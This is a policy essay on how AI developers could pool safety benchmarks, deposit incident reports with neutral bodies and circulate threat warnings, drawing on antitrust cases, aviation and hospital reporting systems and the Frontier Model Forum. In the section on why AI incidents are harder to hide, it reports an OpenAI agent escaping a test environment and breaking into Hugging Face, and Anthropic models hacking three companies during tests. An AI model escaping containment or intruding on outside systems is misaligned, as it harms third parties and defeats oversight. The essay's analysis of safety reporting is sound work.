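The Justice Department withdrew the safety zone in February 2023, and the FTC followed later that year. A department official, quoted by Global Compliance News, argued that using a third party could make an exchange more harmful, and that data over three months old could still be sensitive now that firms use machine learning and pricing algorithms. The department now judges each exchange on its facts.

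The agencies opened a consultation on new guidance in February 2026. The American Action Forum's comment, *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*, recommends restoring a safety zone with a minimum number of contributors, a cap on each one's share, or both. It also describes exchanges of non-economic data as unlikely to raise competition concerns, and most safety measurements would count as non-economic data.

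For now, firms have to learn what they can from enforcement cases. The most useful is the government's case against Agri Stats, a benchmarking company for meat processors, which ended in a proposed settlement in May 2026. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) notes that the government usually treats an exchange as evidence of a separate illegal agreement, but here it argued that the exchange itself caused harm. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) warns about recent and detailed information, and also about data that competitors can trust and that only one side of the market can get.

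A reviewer wants the aggregator of a safety benchmark to audit its data, but the department says that auditing makes an exchange of prices or output more dangerous, because competitors can trust what they read. Developers should therefore audit their safety figures thoroughly and leave prices, costs and output out of the benchmark.

### How Agri Stats reports raised meat prices

Agri Stats has operated since 1985 and recruited all the major US chicken, pork and turkey processors. The complaint in *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (Federal Register, 2026) alleges that the company took data directly from processors' internal accounts, audited the data and sent back thousands of pages of reports, often within a week. Under its "give-to-get" policy, a processor had to submit complete data for every plant. Agri Stats masked some figures but told processors which companies and plants had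 taken part. Some product categories had only two contributors, so each could calculate the other's figure.

The sales reports showed a processor how its price for a product such as boneless chicken breast compared with the national average, where it ranked, and how much more it could make by charging the average. A processor that ranked near the bottom knew it could probably raise its price, because its customers had few cheaper suppliers. An executive at the pork company Smithfield summed up Agri Stats' advice as "Just raise your price." Grocers and restaurants could have used the same figures to bargain, but Agri Stats refused to sell them the reports.

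Other reports helped processors limit supply. In 2009 the chief executive of Sanderson Farms told investors it made no sense to produce more chicken, because information from Agri Stats showed that "nobody's going to ramp up."

The government's economist, Marc Rysman, found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that Agri Stats showed as low as to cut one it showed as high. When Agri Stats stopped its pork and turkey reports, pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%, after allowing for other causes. These are one side's estimates, and the settlement means no trial will test them in this case. But they fit the documents well, and the timing of the price falls is hard to dismiss.

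The settlement bans the sales reports and limits the rest. Its terms differ from those of the old safety zone:

| | Safety zone, until 2023 | Agri Stats' remaining reports |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors to each statistic | At least 5 | At least 3, where the statistic covers half or more of a segment's sales |
| Largest contributor's share | 25% | 70%, in the same statistics |
| Age of the data | Over 3 months | 45 days on average; 90 days after a production decision |
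| Prices | Allowed | Banned |
| Rankings and lists of participants | No specific rule | Banned |
| Who can obtain the results | No specific rule | Any interested buyer, with few exceptions |

Agri Stats has had to follow these terms since May 18, 2026, while the court considers whether to approve the final judgment. The judgment would last ten years, and a monitor chosen by the government would oversee the company for up to seven years. A subsidiary may keep selling broader price reports to anyone, but any new product category must cover at least five processors, none with more than 50% of sales. The advocacy group Economic Liberties objected that Agri Stats can still send consultants to competing processors, limited only by a promise not to give price advice, which the group calls unenforceable.

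The looser limits on contributors do not protect anyone else. AI developers would be wise to follow the stricter figure in each row, except perhaps for the age of the data. A miss rate from four months ago may describe a model that its developer has already replaced, and delaying a purely technical figure protects competition much less than delaying a price.

Private lawsuits have continued alongside the government's case. In August 2026, chicken consumers asked a court to approve a settlement with Agri Stats that would also remove rankings and competitors' prices from its reports (Martin, *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms*, 2026). In the turkey litigation, a judge sent some claims against Tyson and another company to trial in October and ruled for other defendants (Law360, *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit*). The following month, a judge approved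 turkey settlements worth about $90 million (PYMNTS, *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements*, 2026).

### RealPage and recommendations without reports

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The government sued it in August 2024, alleging that the software relied on confidential data from competing landlords, such as the rents their tenants had agreed to pay. A landlord could benefit from a rival's figures without seeing them, because the software used them to calculate its recommended rents.

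RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing, and a North Carolina judge has since approved the deal, according to WSOC-TV. With limited exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competing landlords' confidential data when it recommends a rent. According to the Justice Department (2025), it may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. The models may not identify geographic patterns below the state level. The Justice Department also secured a ban on showing landlords each other's confidential data through the software, "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age".

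In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million in renters' class actions against RealPage and about 50 large landlords, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). RealPage has argued that its settlement with the Justice Department also resolves several states' claims, but the states disagree, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The judge in a separate case in Washington, D.C., has canceled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

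A safety benchmark could cause similar problems even if it included no prices. Meat processors that learned their prices were below average raised them toward it. If A learns that its filter is much stricter than average, its managers may ask why they are turning away customers when their competitors are not. A service that collected every developer's filter settings and recommended a cutoff could have the same effect as RealPage's software, moving all five developers toward the same level of protection at once.

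The weakest developers might also improve after seeing the average, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger. The aggregator can help by publishing the best result next to the average, so that a developer with a good filter still has something to aim for. It should publish the figures to everyone at once, since customers who see them can ask developers for better results. It should also leave out advice to individual developers.

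### Safety measures that developers could pool

A measure suits pooling if developers can define it in the same way, at least five of them have it, and the combined figure is still informative. Some of the likely candidates meet these conditions much better than others:

| Measure | Could developers pool it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate on a common set of dangerous requests | Yes | The average hides the weakest filter |
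| Days between learning of a jailbreak and fixing it | Yes | Agreeing on what counts as fixed |
| Incidents, by type | Yes, for common types | Severe incidents are too rare to hide |
| Harmless requests refused by mistake | Yes, with some delay | Customers choose products partly on this basis |
| Spending on safety | Probably not | It is cost information, and a low average could become a target |
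| Test results for unreleased models | No | Recent results from a few models could reveal a launch |

The time it takes to fix a jailbreak is probably the best figure to pool first. Developers would reveal little about their filters by submitting it, and reviewers would gain a benchmark they now lack. If developer A takes 12 days to fix a serious jailbreak and the pooled average is 3, reviewers have good reason to ask A what went wrong.

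Miss rates matter more, but averaging hides more about them. Suppose five developers, weighted equally, block 96% of dangerous requests on average. All five might block 96%, or four might block everything while the fifth blocks only 80%. The second case is far more dangerous, because someone looking for help with a weapon can try all five models and use the one that blocks the least. The average is also little help in checking A's claim to block nearly all such requests, because A could be the developer at 80%.

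A yes-or-no result would be more useful. The developers could use secure computation to find out whether all five block at least 95% of the requests, and publish only the answer. If the answer were yes, the public would learn that every developer, including A, had met the threshold, without learning anyone's exact rate. If it were no, they would learn that at least one had failed, though not which. The developers could agree beforehand to send a clean team to all five if the answer were no. The agreement should not require anyone to use a particular filter or delay a release, since that would bring back the antitrust problems of a joint pause.

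Even a reliable "yes" would leave most of the reviewers' original questions unanswered, such as whether A's filter fails in Portuguese. If A's miss rate doubled in a year, the pooled figures might not show the increase if another developer improved by the same amount. Even if they did, someone would still have to read an account of what went wrong to find the cause.

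## Depositing incident reports with a neutral body

Developers do not want to give written accounts of their failures to a competitor, or to a regulator that might fine them. They could instead give these reports to a neutral intermediary, which would remove the details that identify the source (called de-identification) and pass on the lessons. American aviation and health care both have intermediaries of this kind.

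### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could fly once the controller cleared them to approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

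The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had aviation expertise and no power to punish anyone, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all file a report, using a form with a strip for their name and contact details. At least two analysts read each report. The analysts, many of them retired pilots or controllers, may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then sends the strip back and keeps no copy, so nobody can ask the reporter anything else. It removes the names of people and airlines, cuts the date down to the month, and replaces the time with a six-hour block before adding the report to a database that anyone can search.

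The returned strip is also the reporter's proof of having filed, which can be worth a lot. The FAA may find that a pilot broke a rule but will waive the fine or suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot reported within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

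A separate regulation prohibits the FAA from using the reports themselves in enforcement, again except for reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

The immunity is narrow, but it gives pilots a selfish reason to report small mistakes promptly. ASRS has received more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year. When analysts see an urgent hazard, they alert whoever can fix it, and these alerts have led to clearer charts and runway markings. However, NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard. It also cannot tell from the reports how common a problem is, because a sudden increase in reports may only mean that pilots read about the problem in NASA's newsletter.

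### Airline data held by MITRE

ASRS depends on someone noticing a problem and writing it down. In 2007 the FAA and the airlines started a second program, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which combines employees' reports with data from flight recorders. The recorders can show that planes often approach a certain runway too fast, even if no pilot reports it. More than 40 airlines have joined, and they operate nearly all US airline flights.

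MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, holds the data under agreements with the airlines that restrict its use to safety. A board of FAA and industry representatives approves the questions that MITRE's analysts may study. The FAA sees combined results rather than individual airlines' records. An airline can compare itself with the combined results but cannot look up a competitor's data.

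Federal rules also bar the FAA from using flight-recorder data from an approved program to punish an airline or its employees, unless the act was criminal or deliberate. A 2012 law exempts airlines' voluntary submissions from public-records requests. In an early study, ASIAS found that cockpit warnings about nearby terrain clustered on certain approaches, including some around San Francisco Bay, and the FAA changed procedures there.

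These protections are weaker against a private lawsuit. In 1997, after an American Airlines crash in Colombia, a federal judge in Florida recognized a limited privilege for pilots' safety reports. But in 2008, after a Comair crash, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to recognize one. An airline therefore cannot be sure that a candid report will stay out of court.

### The privilege Congress gave hospitals

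Hospitals have more protection under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which lets them send accounts of errors to Patient Safety Organizations, independent bodies that analyze the reports and advise hospitals on prevention. The law makes this material privileged, so a patient who sues generally cannot obtain it or use it as evidence. A few exceptions apply, including one for evidence of a crime, which a judge must first examine in private. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly reveals identifiable material can be fined.

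The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, or anything the hospital collects separately for another purpose. Otherwise a hospital could hide the facts of a botched operation by sending them to a PSO. Courts have had the most trouble with reports that state law also requires. In *Tibbs v Bunnell* (2014), the Kentucky Supreme Court held that an incident report required by state regulations was not privileged. Two years later it softened this position, allowing the privilege if the hospital had met its state obligations in some other way. The Florida Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the federal law did not override patients' right under the state constitution to see records of adverse medical incidents.

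Participation is respectable for a voluntary program. The inspector general of the federal health department reported in 2019 that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a PSO. About 80% of those hospitals said its feedback had helped prevent future harm, but hospitals are not neutral judges of their own improvement. The department's national database of PSO reports opened only in 2019, a decade after the program began operating. Some hospitals were still unsure how far the privilege protected them.

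The evidence on actual harm is discouraging. The inspector general estimated that 27% of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018. Those figures cover all causes and do not compare hospitals with and without a PSO, so the program may have helped in ways they don't capture. But a strong legal privilege did not produce a large national improvement by itself.

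### Near-collision data before the Washington crash

A record-keeper can also collect the right warnings without anyone acting on them. The National Academies' *Aviation Safety in the National Capital Region* (2026) recounts the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Reagan National Airport in Washington, which killed all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, then reviewed existing data for earlier warnings.

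Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport handled 944,179 commercial flights. The NTSB counted 15,214 occasions when a commercial plane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other, about one for every 62 flights. Many of these may have been routine, since pilots near the airport often kept apart by watching each other. But in 85 cases, about two a month, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The NTSB also examined voluntary safety reports and FAA data going back to 2011, and found that at least once a month a plane's collision-avoidance system had issued an instruction to climb or descend because of a helicopter.

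The NTSB concluded in January 2026 that the FAA had put a helicopter route too close to a runway approach and had failed to review its routes and the available data regularly. It also blamed the FAA for not acting on earlier recommendations to reduce collision risk, and listed poor sharing and analysis of data among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor. People who worked with the route had raised concerns about it years before the crash, so de-identification can't have been the main obstacle. The FAA could have seen how close the aircraft were coming without knowing which airlines were involved.

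Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*, reports that the board found that 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations on the collision were inadequate, including the agency's position on requiring equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them. The NTSB can at least send a recommendation to a named agency and publicly grade the answer. A record-keeper for AI incidents should have the same power. It should send each serious warning to a named person at every developer, ask for a reply within perhaps 30 days, and publish a list of warnings that developers have not answered.

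### Why AI incidents are harder to hide

An ASRS report about a missed altitude at a busy airport could have come from any of thousands of crews, but a report about a frontier model could have come from only about five companies. Suppose the record-keeper publishes this: "In March, after an update, a developer's biology filter stopped working on Portuguese requests." If public release notes show that only developers A and C updated their filters that month, most readers can narrow the source to those two, and C can identify A because it knows that it had no such failure itself.

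The record-keeper could leave out the month and the language and publish only the lesson, which is to retest a filter in several languages after every update. B and C could still act on that. The record-keeper could also wait to publish until two or three developers report similar failures, but that might leave the others exposed for months. A fast threat alert is better for urgent flaws.

De-identification also offers little protection when an incident has victims outside the company. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI software platform Hugging Face, among other systems. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI came forward on July 21. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three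 companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

These cases resemble that of the two crews who misread the same approach. The technical details differ, but in both cases a cybersecurity test reached systems it should not have. Other developers needed to hear quickly that they should check the isolation of their test environments, and they could do that without knowing which developer was involved. However, ASRS would not have given immunity for something this serious, because an agent breaking into another company's computers is closer to an accident or a crime than to a missed altitude.

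A neutral record-keeper would be most useful for near misses, such as an agent that tries to leave its test environment but fails, or a filter flaw that staff find before anyone exploits it. There would be far fewer reports than in aviation. If five developers each deposited one a week, the record-keeper would receive 260 a year. A few analysts could read every report closely and call the developer with questions, but they would struggle to find patterns in rare kinds of failure.

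### What the FTC inquiry exposes

AI developers also have nothing like the hospitals' privilege, and investigators are already asking for their records. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the FTC opened an inquiry in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House the day before.

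On October 14, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic warned prospective investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design.

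An incident report can create legal risk for a developer if it contradicts the developer's marketing. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and one way to show deception is to compare what a company told customers with what it knew. Suppose A advertises that its filter blocks nearly all dangerous biology requests, but a report it deposited in March describes nine days when the filter did not work in Portuguese. A's own report would be the best evidence against the company, and A would have gained no legal benefit from depositing it.

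A neutral body may not be able to refuse a demand either. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, a nonprofit that evaluates developers' models. The FTC planned to send demands to third-party AI organizations after the first two companies. A body holding candid reports from every leading developer would be a natural next recipient, and private plaintiffs could subpoena it too.

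The record-keeper could copy NASA and, within a few days, return or destroy everything that identifies a source. It would have to do this on a fixed schedule from the start, since destroying files after a subpoena arrives could be a crime. The FTC could still ask A for its own copy. A might try to protect the report by having lawyers prepare it, but legal privilege generally covers communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts, and A could lose the privilege by giving the document to an outsider.

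A contractual promise of confidentiality would still keep the reports from competitors and the press, but not from a court. As a result, A's lawyers would probably remove anything embarrassing from each report, which would usually leave nothing useful in it.

### Proposals for voluntary reporting

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would create a federal record-keeper for AI incidents. His office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes the reporting system as voluntary and modeled on aviation's. Warner had also proposed a voluntary database in a 2024 bill with Republican senator Thom Tillis.

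Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have a year to start collecting reports and open a public database. The bill defines a safety incident as any event that "materially increases" the risk of AI endangering life, health, property or the environment, which is broad enough to cover near misses. NIST would publish examples of what counts. It would also give all reports about the same event a single identifier, look for causes, and consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident.

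The bill would exempt the reports from public-records requests, and filing one would not waive any trade-secret protection or legal privilege that the developer already had. But it would not create a new privilege or stop agencies from using a report to punish the company that filed it. The difference from the older systems is considerable:

| System | Can a regulator use a report to punish the source? | Can the public request it? | Can someone suing the source obtain it? |
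|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | The FAA cannot, except for accidents and crimes | Only without identifying details | NASA has only the de-identified version |
| ASIAS | The FAA generally cannot, except for deliberate or criminal acts | No | Courts disagree about employees' reports |
| PSOs | Generally not | No | Generally not, but original records remain available |
| Warner's database | Yes | No, apart from what NIST publishes | Yes, unless another privilege applies |

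A different part of the same bill does contain a liability shield, for companies that share information about foreign threats with the government or each other. So A could safely report that Chinese hackers had attacked its filter, but not that the filter had failed by itself. The anonymity clause requires NIST to anonymize "those affected" by an incident, which clearly includes victims but may not include the developer whose model caused it.

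NIST would also be a less neutral host than NASA. Under the bill, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, and NIST's director would report violators to the Attorney General. Violators would face fines of at least $100,000 a day. Pilots distrusted the FAA because it both collected reports and enforced the rules, and the bill would give NIST a milder form of this conflict. A university or a nonprofit like MITRE would be a better host, as long as Congress protected its files.

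The bill lists companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers as potential reporters, but not individual employees. ASRS gets its reports from individuals, who do not need their employer's approval. An engineer at A who sees the filter fail may be more candid than A's legal department, so the bill should let employees report directly and protect them from retaliation. Lau and colleagues note that the House's version of the annual defense bill included whistleblower protections in a separate incident-reporting program for the Pentagon's own AI.

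A strong objection to a new privilege is that companies that have endangered people should not be able to bury the evidence. The FTC inquiry may also reveal failures that no voluntary system would. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organizations in a September letter to the Senate, arguing that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose. The groups want binding standards and mandatory independent audits. A bill introduced in the House in June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

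Much of this objection does not apply to the hospital law, which protects the account sent to the PSO but leaves the original records open to investigators. An AI law could do the same. The FTC could still demand A's logs, test results and emails, but not the frank explanation A wrote for the record-keeper. The protection should also exclude crimes and incidents that cause serious harm, as ASRS does. Investigators would lose some convenient evidence, but without the protection much of it would probably never be written down.

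Mandatory reporting would complicate such a law, because the Kentucky and Florida disputes arose where state law gave patients or regulators a claim to the same records. State AI laws already require reports of critical safety incidents. Curi reports that in October a White House task force co-chaired by the FTC's chairman announced an industry-wide mandate to notify the government of incidents immediately. Developers should keep the reports they must file with the government separate from the analysis they volunteer, and the law should specify which is which. The Frontier Model Forum also warns against designing a sharing arrangement that accidentally triggers a reporting duty.

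Warner's bill and the Schiff–Banks bill will both lapse unless Congress passes them before the session ends. Until some law provides a privilege, developers could start by depositing lessons that contain little to sue over, such as a recommended test and the general kind of failure that prompted it. These lessons would lack the details that make an ASRS report worth reading, but B could still use them to find out whether its own filter has the same flaw.

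Reviewers could also use the lessons. B and C could ask A for evidence that it had checked for each problem described in the published lessons about biology filters. If the record-keeper had warned all five developers in April to retest their filters in other languages, and A still had not done so by September, the reviewers would have a specific failure to report. Anonymous reports cannot confirm that A's filter blocks nearly all dangerous requests, however, because A may have had failures that it never reported.

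## Circulating threat warnings through an information-sharing centre

A neutral record-keeper may take weeks to turn an incident report into a lesson it can publish, which is too slow for a jailbreak that already works on every developer's models. Other industries circulate urgent threat warnings through information-sharing centres, often called ISACs (information sharing and analysis centres), which are membership bodies that each serve one industry.

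### How a warning moves through FS-ISAC

Financial firms set up FS-ISAC, one of the first information-sharing centers, in 1999, a year after a presidential directive encouraged critical industries to create them. It is a nonprofit with thousands of member firms in dozens of countries. Dues rise with a firm's size, so a credit union pays far less than a global bank. FS-ISAC vets applicants because a criminal who joined could learn which attacks members had noticed.

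Suppose a bank's employees receive emails linking to a fake payroll page. The bank sends FS-ISAC the page's address and a description of the emails, under its name or anonymously. If the bank gives its name, other members can call its security staff with questions. The bank may prefer to stay anonymous if the attack succeeded and it has not yet told its customers.

Analysts at the centre compare the report with others, check that the address is malicious, and add advice. If they skip this step, a mistake can spread quickly. For example, the fake page might sit on a hosting service that thousands of honest businesses use, and members who blocked the whole service would cut off those businesses too.

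Each warning also carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which tells recipients how widely they may share it. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the protocol. The current version dates from 2022:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
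| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organization's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

These labels do not restrict how recipients use the information. If A described its biology filter in a TLP:RED message, an engineer at B who received it could build the same filter without breaking the protocol. The labels are also not legally binding by themselves, so A would need a contract as well, either an NDA or the centre's membership rules.

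Finally, the centre distributes the warning. Urgent warnings go out by phone, text or email, and routine ones go into a data feed that members' security software can read automatically. Members also discuss attacks on regular calls. In September 2012, when attackers began flooding American banks' websites with traffic, FS-ISAC raised its threat level, and banks that had already been hit could tell the others what to expect. US prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over the campaign, which hit 46 companies, most of them financial. Attacks like these suit an ISAC because the banks faced the same attackers and none of them had to admit a mistake.

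### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection for this kind of exchange. It lets them send each other or the government "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of the fake payroll page, and defensive measures against them, as long as the purpose is cybersecurity.

Under the Act, companies do not violate federal antitrust law by exchanging this information or helping each other investigate and stop an attack. This protection is firmer than the affirmative defense in S. 5105. The Act does not protect price fixing, market division or boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or plans for future competition. So A could warn B about an attack on an unreleased model, but it should leave out the launch date.

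The Act also blocks lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules. One rule requires companies to remove personal information they know is not directly related to the threat. Indicators a company gives the federal government are exempt from public-records requests, and the company keeps any trade-secret protection or legal privilege it had. Regulators generally cannot use the indicators to take action against the company's lawful activities.

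These protections cover only part of what AI developers might want to share. The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that could harm the security of that system or its data. It excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer terms-of-service agreement. Stealing a developer's model weights clearly qualifies. A jailbreak that gets weapons advice out of a model is harder to classify, because the user defeats a safeguard without breaking into anything. A finding that a developer tested its filter badly would almost certainly not qualify.

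Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, thinks the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires. But he told Roll Call that Congress should update them to include the copying of models through distillation (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

### A law that keeps expiring

The Act is in force as of December 8, 2026, but will expire at the end of December 11 unless Congress extends it. A House spending bill would extend it to March 19 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

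Congress let the Act lapse when its original ten-year term ended in September 2025. Lawmakers revived it that autumn until January 30, 2026, and have since relied on short extensions, usually attached to government funding bills. DiMolfetta (2026) describes the latest extension in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. Accounts differ on how often the Act has lapsed. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses, while Matishak refers to "a handful".

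Few people in Congress oppose the Act itself. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include a ban on government pressure over speech on social media. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat who has co-sponsored a ten-year extension, is likely to lead the committee when her party takes control in January. Banks, utilities and other industries want protection through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A draft AI bill from June would also extend the Act through fiscal 2035 (Mollenkamp, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

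The first lapse provided some evidence of how much the legal protection matters. Experts had warned that sharing would stop, but FDD (2026) reported that some companies said they would continue, while others declined to say. A year later, Daniel had not seen "too much change" among organizations that already shared information, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new ones from starting. That is plausible, because established members have colleagues they trust at other firms, while newcomers have only their lawyers' advice. Most AI developers are newcomers, so their agreement should say what members will do during a lapse. For example, they could keep sharing technical warnings but have a lawyer check anything that identifies a customer.

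### Members that only listen

Legal protection does not give anyone a reason to contribute. Suppose developer A takes 20 hours to write up a jailbreak, and the warning saves each of five other developers 30 hours. The others save 150 hours in total, but A gets nothing from its own report. If all six developers write one such report each, A spends 20 hours and saves 150, but it would save the same 150 hours if it only read the others' reports.

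Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn of the University of Maryland analyzed this problem in 2003. They found that sharing could let firms reach the same level of security for less money, but that each firm would be tempted to free-ride on the others unless it had a reason to contribute.

The US Department of Homeland Security runs Automated Indicator Sharing, which sends threat indicators between computers within minutes. In 2018, Nextgov reported that only six organizations outside the federal government were contributing, although about 190 had signed up. Some of the six may have been passing on reports from many companies, so the imbalance between contributors and recipients was probably less extreme than it looks.

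In 2024 the department's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through the program had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. One important cause was that a major contributor, a federal agency, stopped sharing because of security concerns. The inspector general also criticized the department's cybersecurity agency for doing too little to recruit and keep contributors. The 2015 Act was in force throughout those years, so a lack of legal protection cannot explain the fall.

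The number of indicators shared is a poor measure of success, since one contributor can supply millions of them and most may be useless. A centre for AI developers should track how many members contributed in the last three months, how long they took to report a new attack, and how many warnings led another member to change something. If one developer supplied most of the warnings, the centre would be in trouble even if the total kept rising.

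Free-riding should be easier to prevent among six developers than among thousands of banks, because everyone would soon notice who never contributed. The members could also make access depend on contributing. But a strict quota would encourage members to pad their reports with trivial jailbreaks, and a developer might have nothing to report in a quiet month. It would be better to ask silent members to confirm that they had looked for attacks and found nothing worth sharing.

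### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing frontier developers have to an ISAC. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It first shared information through informal briefings. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum notified researchers at the other firms, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

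All six members have signed the voluntary agreement of March 2025. Its three categories of information differ in how much they reveal about the firm that shares them:

| Category | Examples | What sharing could reveal about the contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data | A flaw in its own model, though often one that rivals' models have too |
| Threats | Suspected attackers, their methods, technical traces of an attack | Mostly that someone attacked it |
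| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with weapons, conduct cyberattacks or act autonomously | How powerful and dangerous its own model is |

Recipients may use the shared information in nine ways, including training their models to fix known safety gaps, improving their tests and detecting misuse. For example, if one developer shares a jailbreak, another can train its model to resist it. The Frontier Model Forum chose a narrow scope so that the specialists who build defenses would get information they could act on without searching through low-value reports.

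The biggest American developer outside the agreement is SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are also outside it, as are Nvidia and the startup Reflection, which both release open models. If a jailbreak works on both A's model and Grok, the agreement gives A no channel for warning SpaceXAI, and a user A has blocked can switch to Grok. In February 2026 the Forum said it planned to try sharing with other frontier companies, and it was still working on this in May.

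The Frontier Model Forum's February update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used it to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May, the Forum said that sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms.

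These accounts omit most of what an outsider would need to judge that success, including the number of warnings, who contributed them, how quickly they arrived and which flaws members fixed as a result. The Forum also has not explained what happens to a member that misuses information. It should not publish working jailbreaks, but it could release a yearly count of warnings by category, the median time to a fix and the number of members that contributed, which would not single out any member if all six did.

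### Sharing warnings about distillation

In 2026 the members found that their commercial and safety interests coincide on preventing distillation attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of the campaigns against Claude that Schiff's office later cited in support of S. 5105, and called for coordinated action across the industry. On April 6, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three American companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts.

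Distillation is hard for one developer to spot. The campaigns against Claude averaged about 670 exchanges per account, and a busy programmer could easily produce that many. To detect distillation, developers have to notice that thousands of accounts send similar questions, use similar payment methods or connect through the same services.

The copiers also spread their requests across developers. In a joint advisory that September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) described how six Chinese companies had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies reached the models through cloud providers, resellers and proxy services, and their software automatically switched routes when a developer blocked one. If developer A tells developer B which proxy service a campaign has been using, B can check for it before the traffic moves to B's models.

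The agencies labeled their advisory TLP:CLEAR, so both SpaceXAI and the companies accused in it could read it without joining anything. A public warning reaches every target, but attackers can also learn from it what the defenders know, so the most useful technical traces usually circulate under a stricter label.

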